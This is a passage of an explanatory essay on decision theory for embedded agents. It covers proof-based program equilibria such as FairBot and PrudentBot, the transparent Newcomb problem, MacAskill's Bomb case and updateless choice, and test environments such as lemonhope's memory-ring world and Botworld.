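PrudentBot's designers defend exploiting CooperateBot, which may seem unkind, by arguing that many things in the world could count as a CooperateBot. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. This is formally a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

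PrudentBot needs to check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program of this proof-based kind checks only how its opponent treats it. If the program cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, as CooperateBot does. The program therefore cannot distinguish the two and must cooperate with both.

No program is best against every opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that cooperates with every program except that one. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so defects against PrudentBot. The paper describes such opponents as unlikely in practice, but finds no formal standard of optimality that would justify ignoring them.

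### Proofs of limited length

A program that runs on a real computer has to stop searching for proofs at some point, so Critch limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. The earlier argument might then fail, because the proof that both programs cooperate has to describe searches through proofs of up to k characters and still fit within k characters.

Write □[n] S for "S has a proof of at most n characters". Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is that if the system can prove, for all k,

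□[f(k)] p(k) → p(k)

then there is some number K such that it can prove p(k) for every k above K. For the two FairBots, f(k) is simply k. The condition holds because each of them cooperates if it finds a proof of p(k), so they cooperate whenever k is large enough.

The theorem assumes that the proof system can represent every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols and use abbreviations. It also assumes that proofs about other proofs are not too long. If a statement has a proof of k characters, the system may need a longer proof, of up to E(k) characters, to show that the first proof exists. The limit f(k) has to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. Critch expects E(k) to be roughly proportional to k in systems built for easy checking, in which case any limit that grows faster than log k is enough. The proof of cooperation can be short because it only has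 to mention the number k, which takes about log k symbols, without going through the search step by step.

Critch extends the result to different programs that each cooperate whenever there is a proof of the opponent's cooperation within the program's proof-length limit. This limit must rise fast enough with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such programs cooperate if their limits are high enough. Critch proves that high enough limits exist but does not calculate them.

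Duclaux and colleagues worked out the details for a specific proof system and checked them in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. They confirmed that two bounded FairBots cooperate, but the result for PrudentBot is uncertain. PrudentBot has to prove that its opponent would fail to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates before it cooperates with FairBot or a copy of itself. The unbounded PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system for this, but the bounded one needs a proof no longer than k that a search of length k fails.

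Nobody knows whether such a proof fits within the length limit, because it is an open question whether the system can prove in about n symbols that it has no contradiction of length about n. If the proof fits, bounded versions of PrudentBot, the most successful program in the table, cooperate with each other and with FairBot. Otherwise, both matches end in mutual defection.

### Several equilibria, unequal payoffs and cost

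Access to source code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, since neither programmer gains by switching alone. Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria among eight programs, including the bounded FairBot, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The equilibria fell into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. The third includes an equilibrium in which each programmer picks at random among three programs, and both sides cooperate with probability 11/18.

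In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each programmer chooses FairBot with probability at least 1/9. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population of the eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of the populations that included two more programs. These results depend on which programs are available, and those from evolving populations may not apply to two programmers who each submit one program.

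In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In other games, they may prefer different agreements, and programs like FairBot then face a bargaining problem that proofs alone cannot settle. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* lists this as an open problem, along with how three programs could divide a prize that they lose unless a majority agrees on the split.

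Search time is a more immediate obstacle. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so a bounded FairBot would eventually finish but takes far too long to be practical. Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do without running them.

### A similarity score instead of source code

Oesterheld and colleagues studied a game in which each program receives only a number that measures how different the two programs are, instead of the other program's code.

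In the paper's main example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives the defector 1. Each programmer chooses a threshold for their program. Each program then receives a number, which is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the gap is 0, so the number never exceeds 1 and both programs always cooperate.

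Suppose one programmer lowers her threshold from 1 to 1 − x, where x is small. The gap is now x, so her program defects with probability 2x and her opponent's with probability x. She gains 2x from her own defections and loses 3x from her opponent's, which leaves her worse off by x. A higher threshold would not help her, because it would also widen the gap and make her opponent defect more. It is therefore an equilibrium for both programmers to set their thresholds at 1. With the payoffs of the twin dilemma, where cooperating gives the other player only 2, the gain and the loss from a lower threshold cancel.

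Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as they could secure against an opponent trying to hurt them. The range of equilibria is much narrower in symmetric games where each act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma. If the measure also treats the players alike, rates copies as most similar and reveals little about very different programs, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff. This result helps with choosing among several equilibria, but not with bargaining in asymmetric games.

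They also trained neural networks on a version of the dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are themselves complicated to learn. The payoff to each player was −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Two untrained networks that took turns adapting to each other generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs, because a network benefits from responding to similarity only if its opponent already does so.

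In another 28 runs, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. This time, 26 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the first stage, then cooperated less as they adapted to each other. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that similarity signals can also lead language models to cooperate.

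Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program learns about its opponent's identity. Each program receives a signal that gives a probability for each possible opponent, and it cooperates if the total probability of opponents it would cooperate with reaches a threshold. In one series of tests with a threshold of 0.8, all simulated populations defected when the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent, and all cooperated when it removed 48%. With a threshold of 0.5, removing 14% was enough for cooperation.

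They also prove that some information is useless for cooperation. Suppose each programmer can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. Then, if neither programmer chooses at random, the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

### Agents that write and read programs

In an open tournament in 2013, each program received its opponent's code. The top three programs ignored that code and played at random, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026). Language models now make it practical to analyse an unfamiliar program.

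Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten turns against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments removed and class names disguised, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code.

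In a further experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other, in ten runs of ten rounds. In each round, two programs played ten turns of the prisoner's dilemma, and before the next round the model could inspect the opponent's last program and rewrite its own. The programs analysed their opponent's code much less after the first round. They also became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which repeats the opponent's last move. Their cooperation is therefore probably due more to repeated play, where a player can retaliate, than to program equilibrium.

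In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), Lin, Zhu and colleagues had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program as the best response to its opponent's current code, using payoffs and software tests as feedback. This worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. Players in such games mostly want the same thing, so these results are weak evidence about the prisoner's dilemma.

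Glass replaced programs with strategies written as short documents in plain English. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads two of them and decides whether the first shares a sum of money with the second or keeps it all. Each strategy in a pair plays both roles, so their combined payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Sharing costs the giver about a fifth of what the receiver gains.

Of the nine strategies in Glass's first tournament, one always shares, one always takes and seven share only under certain conditions. All seven shared with copies of themselves and took from the strategy that always takes, which came last. Three of the seven also took from the strategy that always shares, much as PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. Another strategy, Chivalry, treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer, so it took from those three. A strategy that exploits unconditional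 cooperators can therefore lose the cooperation of players that read its code.

The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares if and only if the other strategy would share with it. This is FairBot's rule without the requirement of a proof. Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate, but when Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking both fit its instructions. The language model therefore had to choose between them, and it chose to share.

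## The transparent Newcomb problem: choosing after seeing the prediction

A program can forecast what another program will do by reading its code. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a predictor forecasts the agent's choice, and the agent sees the result of the forecast before acting.

Both boxes are open to view. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expects that the agent, on seeing it full, will take it alone, and is otherwise empty. With a perfect predictor, the world program is:

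```
U():
    if A(full) = 1 then second_box = 1,000,000
    else second_box = 0
    if second_box = 1,000,000 then seen = full
    else seen = empty
    if A(seen) = 2 then return second_box + 1,000
    else return second_box
```

As before, act 1 is taking one box and act 2 is taking both. A() now takes what the agent sees as its input. The predictor always runs A on "full", even if the agent will face an empty box.

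### Origins and Parfit's hitchhiker

Gibbard and Harper (1978) described the earliest known version in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, about forty years before most of the debate over it. Their subject first takes the contents of the opaque box, learns what they are, and then decides whether to take the thousand dollars as well. In Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), both boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecasts how the agent would respond to a full one. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the problem to Drescher, while MacDermott and colleagues credit Gibbard and Harper with the variant and Drescher with the rule that the predictor forecasts this response. The word "transparency" is also confusing because the philosophers Derek Parfit and David Gauthier used it in the 1980s to mean that other people can predict the agent, not that the agent can see into the boxes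 (Greene 2018, *Success-First Decision Theories*).

In Parfit's story about a hitchhiker, an agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, being left behind costs the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The question is whether the agent should pay once in the city.

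The payoffs are −1,000,000 for an agent left in the desert, −1,000 for one who rides and pays, and 0 for one who rides and keeps the money. Adding 1,001,000 to every payoff changes no decision and gives 1,000, 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. These are the payoffs of the transparent Newcomb problem for an agent that takes both boxes whenever the second is empty. Paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind.

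Many people nevertheless think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because one story makes death in the desert vivid, while the other makes the untaken money vivid. They also note that a hitchhiker who refuses to pay betrays someone who saved their life. Avoiding that betrayal could be a good reason to pay, because an agent that values gratitude or honesty has different payoffs. For a fair comparison, the driver should be a machine without feelings whose only goal is for the agent to burn $1,000 in the street. Paying then looks much stranger, though it still gets the agent out of the desert.

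### Why CDT and EDT agents take both boxes

If the agent sees the million, neither act can change what is in the boxes or provide further evidence about it, so CDT and EDT agents both value taking one box at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,001,000. In a causal graph, observing the forecast blocks the path through which the act carried information about it in the original problem. If the agent sees that the second box is empty, both theories recommend taking the $1,000.

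In one sentence of their paper, MacDermott and colleagues appear to say that CDT recommends taking one box in this problem. This is a slip, because CDT recommends taking both in their own table and calculations.

The result matters most for EDT, because its defenders often ask causal decision theorists "why ain'cha rich?" EDT agents leave the original problem as millionaires, but Greene points out that this success does not generalise. When both boxes are transparent, EDT and CDT agents both tend to end up poor, so someone who follows a third theory can ask both the same question.

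In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) defended causal decision theory by arguing that two-boxers never had the option of a million, because the predictor reserved it for irrational agents. He admitted that evidential decision theorists could consistently reject this defense. If a predictor announced that it would reward whichever choice EDT counts as irrational, the announcement would make that choice good news and therefore rational by EDT's standard, which contradicts the story. But Lewis's proof concerns an agent that has not yet seen whether it got the reward. An agent that already sees the million learns nothing about it from its own choice, so EDT counts taking both boxes as rational. The predictor can then reward agents that would take only one box, so evidential decision theorists need the same defense Lewis gave.

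### Four policies

A deterministic agent has four possible policies, because it can take one box or both if it sees that the second box is full, and one or both if it sees that the box is empty. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* names these policies. A conformist does what the predictor appears to have forecast, and a rebel does the opposite.

| Policy | On full | On empty | Payoff, perfect predictor | Expected payoff, 99% predictor |
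|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | one | one | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Conformist | one | both | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Two-boxer | both | both | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Rebel | both | one | $0 | $10,010 |

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take only one box on seeing the million always sees it. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million always finds that box empty instead, and gets $1,000 if it then takes both boxes or nothing if it takes only the empty one. No policy earns $1,001,000, the payoff that makes taking both boxes look attractive.

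If the predictor is fallible, the first two rows no longer tie. When it wrongly leaves the second box empty, the conformist still collects the $1,000, so the conformist policy is the best of the four. It beats always two-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above about 0.50025, barely better than chance.

### Updateless choice

An updateless agent chooses from this table before it looks at the boxes. It becomes a conformist, so it leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees the million.

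MacDermott and colleagues show that this departs from ordinary EDT and CDT in two ways. The agent evaluates policies instead of acts, and it does not condition on what it has seen. Evaluating policies is not enough by itself. If the agent sees the million and counts only the cases in which the box is full, the two-boxer and rebel policies get $1,001,000 while the other two get $1,000,000, so the agent again takes both boxes.

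Being updateless is also separate from FDT's view that an agent can affect everything that computes its decision function. The following table shows the difference by comparing the transparent Newcomb problem with the twin dilemma. "Updateful" means that the agent conditions on its observations.

| | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | defect |
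| Updateful FDT | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | cooperate |

In the first column, the agent's choice depends only on whether it is updateless. Even an updateless CDT agent takes one box, because its policy physically causes the forecast. In the second column, being updateless makes no difference, as explained earlier.

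FDT in Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation is updateless in a slightly different way. The agent does not choose a whole policy. It asks what its function should return for the input "full", and treats its observation only as telling it which output to consider. Let q be the probability that it would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. With a 99% predictor, the calculation is:

- Return "one box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × 1,000 = 990,000 + 10q.
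- Return "both boxes": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × 1,000 = 10,010 + 990q.

The first is larger for every q between 0 and 1. The agent can see that the box is full, but when it considers taking both, it imagines a world in which the box would probably be empty. It thinks that if its function returned something else, the predictor would have forecast something else. This does not require it to believe that its act sends a signal back in time.

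### When no prediction fits, or two do

In some versions of the problem, the second box is full if and only if the agent actually takes one box. Gauthier and the philosopher Frank Arntzenius wrote about such versions. This simpler rule does not determine what happens for half of the policies, although the problem sounds the same.

A forecast is consistent if it leads the agent to do what it says. We can check each policy by supposing the box full, then supposing it empty:

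| Policy | If the box is full | If the box is empty | Consistent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxer | takes one | takes one | full only |
| Conformist | takes one | takes both | full and empty |
| Two-boxer | takes both | takes both | empty only |
| Rebel | takes both | takes one | none |

If we match "full" with taking one box and "empty" with taking both, a consistent forecast is a fixed point of the policy, a value that the policy maps to itself. A constant policy has one fixed point, the conformist's policy has two, and the rebel's has none.

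The difficulty also appears when we try to write the new rule as a program. U() must run A(seen) to determine whether to fill the box, but it can't run A(seen) until that is determined. The original rule avoids this circle because the predictor runs A(full), which has a definite value whatever the box contains.

No predictor can show its forecast to a rebel and be right, so "the predictor is accurate" is partly a claim about the agent. A weaker claim about accuracy fails for the same reason. Suppose the predictor has filled the second box in 99% of the cases where an agent takes one box. A rebel takes one box only when the second is empty, so for a rebel the figure is 0%.

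One solution is to forbid policies such as the rebel's, as the philosopher Christopher Meacham did. This is awkward for a theory of embedded agents, since anyone can write the rebel as a two-line program. MacDermott and colleagues prefer the general principle that an accurate forecast should depend on the agent's policy and not on its act. A problem built this way has a definite result for every policy, because the forecast can influence the act without the act having to influence the forecast.

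### Steering an agent by what it sees

A conformist under the simpler rule raises a different problem, because whichever prediction the predictor reveals will come true. If the predictor fills the box, the agent takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. If it leaves the box empty, the agent takes both and gets $1,000. The rule doesn't determine which prediction the predictor makes, so the predictor can choose how much the agent gets.

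Even in a well-defined problem, a predictor can exploit an agent by controlling what the agent learns. One example is XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised and Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to its house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either there are no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the agent will not pay. The letter explains this rule.

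An EDT agent that receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means there are no termites and refusing means there are, so paying is much better news. A CDT agent refuses because its payment cannot affect the termites.

Let t be the probability of termites. An agent with a policy of paying loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, and one with a policy of refusing loses 1,000,000t. The policy affects when the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites. A payer receives the letter when the house is sound, and a refuser receives it when the house has termites. An updateless agent therefore refuses, even if it otherwise follows evidential decision theory. Ignoring the news saves the agent money here, whereas in the transparent Newcomb problem it means giving up money the agent could take.

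### Refusing $1,000 in plain sight

To show how odd this is, Greene adapts a story from the philosopher James Joyce. A rich psychologist who is very good at predicting people stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he put $1,000,000 into your account if he predicted that you would refuse the bill. In the transparent version he also tells you whether he made the deposit. If he did, the million is yours whatever you do now, so it is hard to see what you gain by refusing the bill. Refusing corresponds to taking one box, and Arntzenius called people who do that in the transparent case "insane".

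Greene thinks each side runs a different thought experiment. To find out what an act causes, we keep the account balance fixed and compare people who accept with people who refuse. Those who accept end up $1,000 richer. To find out what following a decision theory causes, we let the psychologist make his predictions about followers of each theory and compare their wealth. Followers of a theory that recommends refusing usually get a million dollars, while followers of one that recommends accepting usually get a thousand. Both experiments measure causal effects, so on this view a person can take one box without rejecting causal reasoning.

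This diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't settle which experiment should guide someone who is already reaching for the bill. A causal decision theorist can accept every result of the second experiment and reply that the person is now choosing an act and acquired a decision theory long ago.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill turns the objection into a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent that is certain of its situation and of what each act would yield should choose the act that yields most. Such an agent doesn't need expected utilities, so MacAskill argues that it doesn't need to decide between theories of how to calculate them. Taking only one box when the million is visible violates the principle, and so does paying the driver after reaching the city.

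### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known example has higher stakes. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but you can see a live bomb in it, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. A predictor put the bomb there because it forecast that you would take Right on seeing it. If it had forecast that you would take Left, it would have kept that box empty. Its error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice cannot affect your reputation or any later dealings.

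CDT and EDT recommend Right. FDT recommends Left, because if your function returned "Left" for this input, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and there would be no bomb. MacAskill considers FDT's recommendation absurd, since you can see the bomb.

FDT compares the expected costs of the two policies. Let D be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. An agent whose policy is to take Left finds a bomb there only if the predictor errs, so its expected cost is D divided by a trillion trillion. An agent whose policy is to take Right almost always finds a bomb in Left and pays $100. Left is therefore the better policy if D is less than about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Someone who considers death infinitely bad would take Right by this calculation, but by the same reasoning could never cross a road, because crossing carries some risk of death.

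*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* replies that critics overlook the dependence between the agent and the predictor. This dependence explains why FDT recommends Left, but MacAskill already describes the theory's reasoning this way. He objects that this reasoning should not matter once the agent can see the bomb.

A more effective reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay, and agents who follow it die in the desert. This should trouble anyone who thinks paying is rational, but not MacAskill, who can draw the same distinction as in the twin dilemma between the right sort of person to be and the right act.

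Bomb also differs from the hitchhiker's case in ways that help explain why fewer people accept FDT's advice in Bomb. An agent with a policy of paying will regularly reach the city and pay, and each time it is better off than if it had stayed in the desert. An agent with a policy of taking Left faces the bomb only when the policy has failed. The verdict also depends on an error rate that nobody could have good evidence for. If the predictor were wrong 1% of the time, Left would be the better policy only if D were below $9,900. A person who is about to take Left and sees a bomb has good reason to doubt the stated rate, because at that rate, seeing one was almost impossible. The example rules out this doubt by stipulation, but the doubt may still affect our intuitions.

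### Might the agent be the simulation?

An agent may be able to take one box without giving up CDT. As in the original problem, an agent that sees a full box may be a simulation run by the predictor, and the simulation's choice determines whether the real agent's box contains the million. Suppose the simulated and real agents both care only about the real agent's money. Taking one box gains at least $999,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real. A CDT agent therefore takes one box if it thinks the probability that it is the simulation is more than about 1 in 1,000. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* argues that this uncertainty would make both CDT and EDT agents act as if they were updateless, and so end up rich.

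Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends a similar position for the original problem. He argues that a predictor can be near-perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts, and that the simulated person, if conscious, could not tell that they were simulated. CDT then recommends taking one box. A predictor that relies on statistical patterns among people is much less accurate and gives the chooser no reason to suspect they are simulated, so Neal recommends taking both boxes.

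The argument is less useful in Bomb. Suppose the predictor simulates you looking at a bomb. If you expect to take Left, you should be almost certain that you are the simulation, because the real you would hardly ever see a bomb. Taking Left then saves the real you $100. But if you expect to take Right, the real you will see the bomb too, so you may think you are equally likely to be real or simulated. Taking Left would then mean a 50% chance of burning to death to save $100. Each choice looks right to an agent that already expects to make it, so CDT with this uncertainty gives no single answer.

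The argument also depends on the predictor simulating the agent. A predictor could instead prove what A(full) returns without running it, as FairBot does with its opponents. The agent would then have no reason to think it might be a simulation, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes, even though each policy would have the same payoff as before.

### Binding and dynamic consistency

Everyone agrees that if the agent can bind itself before the forecast, it should commit to taking one box on seeing the million. With a 99% predictor, a CDT agent that is going to take both boxes expects $11,000. If it could make this commitment, it would expect $990,010, so it would pay up to $979,010 for that ability, as would an EDT agent. Schwarz reports that many of his students who took one box in the original problem did so because committing to it in advance makes the million likely, and that after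 some discussion they agreed that the same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to perform the act without binding yourself. The predictor responds to what the agent will do, whether or not a contract or device forces the agent to do it. Binding can be expensive and requires foresight, but an agent that acts as it would have bound itself to act avoids the expense and doesn't need the foresight. MacDermott and colleagues make the same observation about updateless agents. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating theories such as FDT as theories of commitment.

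The causal decision theorist replies that the two cases differ, because binding yourself before the forecast causes the million to be there, while leaving the $1,000 afterwards only loses you $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that it can be rational to plan one action and later rational to take another. Yudkowsky and Soares find it odd for the correct theory of choice to recommend that its followers stop using it as soon as they can.

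Another objection to EDT concerns the value of information. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the boxes, even though that information is free and true. If the predictor takes the blindfold into account, the agent faces the original problem, where it takes one box and expects $990,000. Seeing the boxes lowers its expected payoff by $979,000. A CDT agent gains nothing from a blindfold because it takes both boxes either way.

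The general principle at stake is dynamic consistency, which Schwarz states in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* as the requirement that a plan is rational to choose if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step. He examines whether CDT violates this requirement in Newcomb Insurance, a case from a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. One box is empty, and the other contains $100 if a predictor forecast that you would take it alone. After choosing, but before learning what you won, you must bet on whether the forecast was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

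| Plan | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The predictor is very reliable, so once you have taken your boxes you should bet that it was right. A CDT agent who knows this may reasonably take one box and then bet "right". But whatever the forecast was, taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have earned $50 more. If the agent instead takes both boxes and bets "right", taking one box and betting "wrong" would have earned $50 more. Either way, choosing well at each step produces a plan that another plan dominates. The agent cannot blame the timing of the forecast here, because the predictor made it before either choice.

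Schwarz doesn't think this refutes CDT, because at each step you control only your present choice and should treat your later choices like those of another person. Two players who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma would have done better by both cooperating, but neither could bring that about alone. Similarly, the fact that a plan would have been better if you could have chosen all of it at once gives you no reason to carry out your part. This position is consistent, but an agent that treats its later self like another person has to spend resources on devices to control that self, while an updateless agent can rely on its later self without them.

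### A prior that foresees everything

An updateless agent also needs some set of beliefs with which to evaluate its policies. This is easy in the table of four policies, because the predictor's rule and accuracy are part of the problem. An agent in the world has to learn about predictors by observation, but it is supposed to leave those observations out when it evaluates its policies.

The first difficulty is the number of policies. With two observations and two acts, there are four. An agent that receives twenty yes-or-no signals before choosing once between two acts has about a million possible histories and therefore about 2^1,000,000 policies, too many for any agent to compare one by one.

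Choosing the agent's starting beliefs is even harder. Suppose it gives some probability to the ordinary predictor and some to a different being, which pays $1,000,000 to any agent that would take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. The agent then meets the ordinary predictor and learns that the other being does not exist. An updateful agent drops that possibility, but an updateless agent gives it the same weight as at the start. If it originally considered the other being more likely, it therefore takes both boxes, one of which the predictor has left empty. A bad prior would do lasting damage, because an updateless agent uses evidence only to determine which part of its policy to carry out, never to revise the policy.

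*Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* raises a related doubt about whether the agent should "forget" that it saw the full box. The agent may never have known about the predictor without also knowing what was in the box. It would then have to reason from a state of mind that nobody has been in, and it is unclear what else to erase. This question is more pressing in counterfactual mugging, where an agent pays for a prize it already knows it has not won.

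One compromise is for the agent to update on everything it learns up to some date and be updateless from then on. This gives it a sensible prior based on real experience. But a predictor may have examined the agent and made its forecast before that date, when the agent had not yet adopted the policy. If the agent leaves the $1,000 behind only in problems that begin after the date, it takes both boxes in earlier ones, and a predictor that foresaw this will have left the second box empty.

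## Simulated worlds that contain the agent: Botworld and a memory tape

Every world program so far has been a few lines long, and the agent has known its full text. In the transparent Newcomb problem, U() makes the prediction by calling A(full). The predictor takes up no room, and nothing the agent does can damage it. Such programs are enough to work out which policy pays best, but they leave out much of what makes Emmy's position hard. She would have to notice that something in her world had copied her and work out what it was doing, using a mind that is itself part of that world.

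A few people have designed simulated worlds that restore these difficulties. The agent, the money and the predictor are all part of the same world and obey the same rules.

### What a test world has to express

The most explicit proposal is *Creating Environments to Design and Test Embedded Agents*, which the user lemonhope posted on the AI Alignment Forum in August 2019. Everyone at that summer's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) fellowship spent 22 August writing up ideas for the forum, according to *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019).

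lemonhope begins with a list of dilemmas that the world must be able to express. It includes the twin prisoner's dilemma and the transparent Newcomb problem, but lemonhope singles out the 5-and-10 problem as the one that matters most. The post gives no reason, though there is a good one. The 5-and-10 problem needs no copies and no predictor, so a world that cannot express it is unlikely to manage the others. It is also the only one of the three in which everybody agrees on what a good score is.

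lemonhope separates the task of setting up a dilemma from two others, in which the agent has to discover what situation it is in and then act well. A world program makes the set-up easy but skips the discovery, because the agent receives the text of U(). lemonhope rules out this kind of help because the same agent should face many dilemmas, and it is trivial to write a program that passes one. For example, a program that always returns 10 passes the 5-and-10 problem without using any information about the problem.

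| Dilemma | What the world must contain | What the agent must be able to discover |
|---|---|---|
| 5-and-10 | Agent code that the agent can read, and two acts with fixed payoffs | Which acts are available and what each one pays |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | A second run of the same code, and payoffs that depend on both runs | That the other program is a copy of its own |
| Transparent Newcomb | A predictor that runs or analyses the agent first, then shows it the result | That the contents of the box depend on its own policy |

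### A ring of memory

lemonhope's design is mostly borrowed from Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two players each write a program in a simple machine language, and both programs run in the same memory. An instruction pointer for each program marks the place it has reached. The programs can overwrite any part of the memory, including each other, and a player wins by hijacking the other program's pointer. Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, calls Core War a model of nearly fully embedded agents. He says "nearly" because the pointers themselves belong to the machine and no program can rewrite them.

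In lemonhope's version, the world is a finite ring of memory slots. Each slot holds a value and two marks, one showing whether it is money and the other whether an instruction pointer is there. An instruction takes up three slots, one for the operation and two for the addresses it applies to. Addresses are relative, such as "five slots ahead", so they don't reveal a program's position on the ring. An agent is just a pointer. At each time step, every pointer in turn executes its instruction and then, unless the instruction was a jump, moves ahead three slots.

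Most of the instructions copy, add, subtract, compare or jump. Three more unusual ones are DIE, which kills an agent that executes it, JIM, which jumps if a given slot is money, and JIP, which jumps if a given slot contains a pointer. An agent has no input channel, so it learns about the world by making its next step depend on what some slot contains.

Agents collect money with their pointers, and nobody can create more. A researcher would supply a file for each agent and a file describing the environment, which would mark where the agents start and limit their size. The simulator would return the number of dollars each agent collected. lemonhope also imagined a contest in which people develop agents on public environments and the organiser scores them on private ones, so that an agent tuned to a particular puzzle would do badly.

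The post sketches the prisoner's dilemma and the transparent Newcomb problem in this world but not the 5-and-10 problem, which looks easy to set up. We could put five slots of money on one side of the agent and ten on the other, and end the run before it could reach both. Any program that counts the money before it moves would then take the ten. Spurious proofs, the difficulty that makes the problem interesting, affect only an agent that reasons formally about its own code, and a long proof search written in these instructions would need a great deal of memory and time. Most agents that solved the problem in the ring would therefore never encounter that difficulty.

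In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the predictor, Omega, copies one agent to two places, and each copy cooperates by going right or defects by going left. Because addresses are relative, the copies cannot tell themselves apart if the ring looks the same from both places. But the pointers take turns within each time step, so the copy that goes first could write DIE into the slot that the other is about to execute. Two identical programs would then have different outcomes, which cannot happen in a world program that calls A() twice.

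### Botworld

Botworld is an older and more elaborate world, which Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein finished and released in April 2014. MIRI's *New Report* announced it as a toy environment for studying agents that modify themselves. Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update together, each according to its own contents and those of its neighbours. A Botworld cell can hold any number of robots and items, whereas a cell in Conway's Game of Life, the best-known cellular automaton, is either on or off. lemonhope thought that Botworld was too complex, and that dilemmas in the Game of Life would be far too long to write by hand.

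The program code in Soares (2014), *Illiterate Botworld*, shows exactly how the world runs. A robot has a frame with a certain strength, a processor with a certain speed, a set of carried items, and a memory made of registers. One register holds its program, another its input and another its output. Each step of the world goes like this:

1. The simulator reads a command from each robot's output register. A robot can move, lift an item, drop one, inspect a robot, destroy a robot, build a robot or pass.
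2. It resolves conflicts. If two robots try to lift the same item, neither gets it.
3. It carries out the commands and updates the robots and items in each cell.
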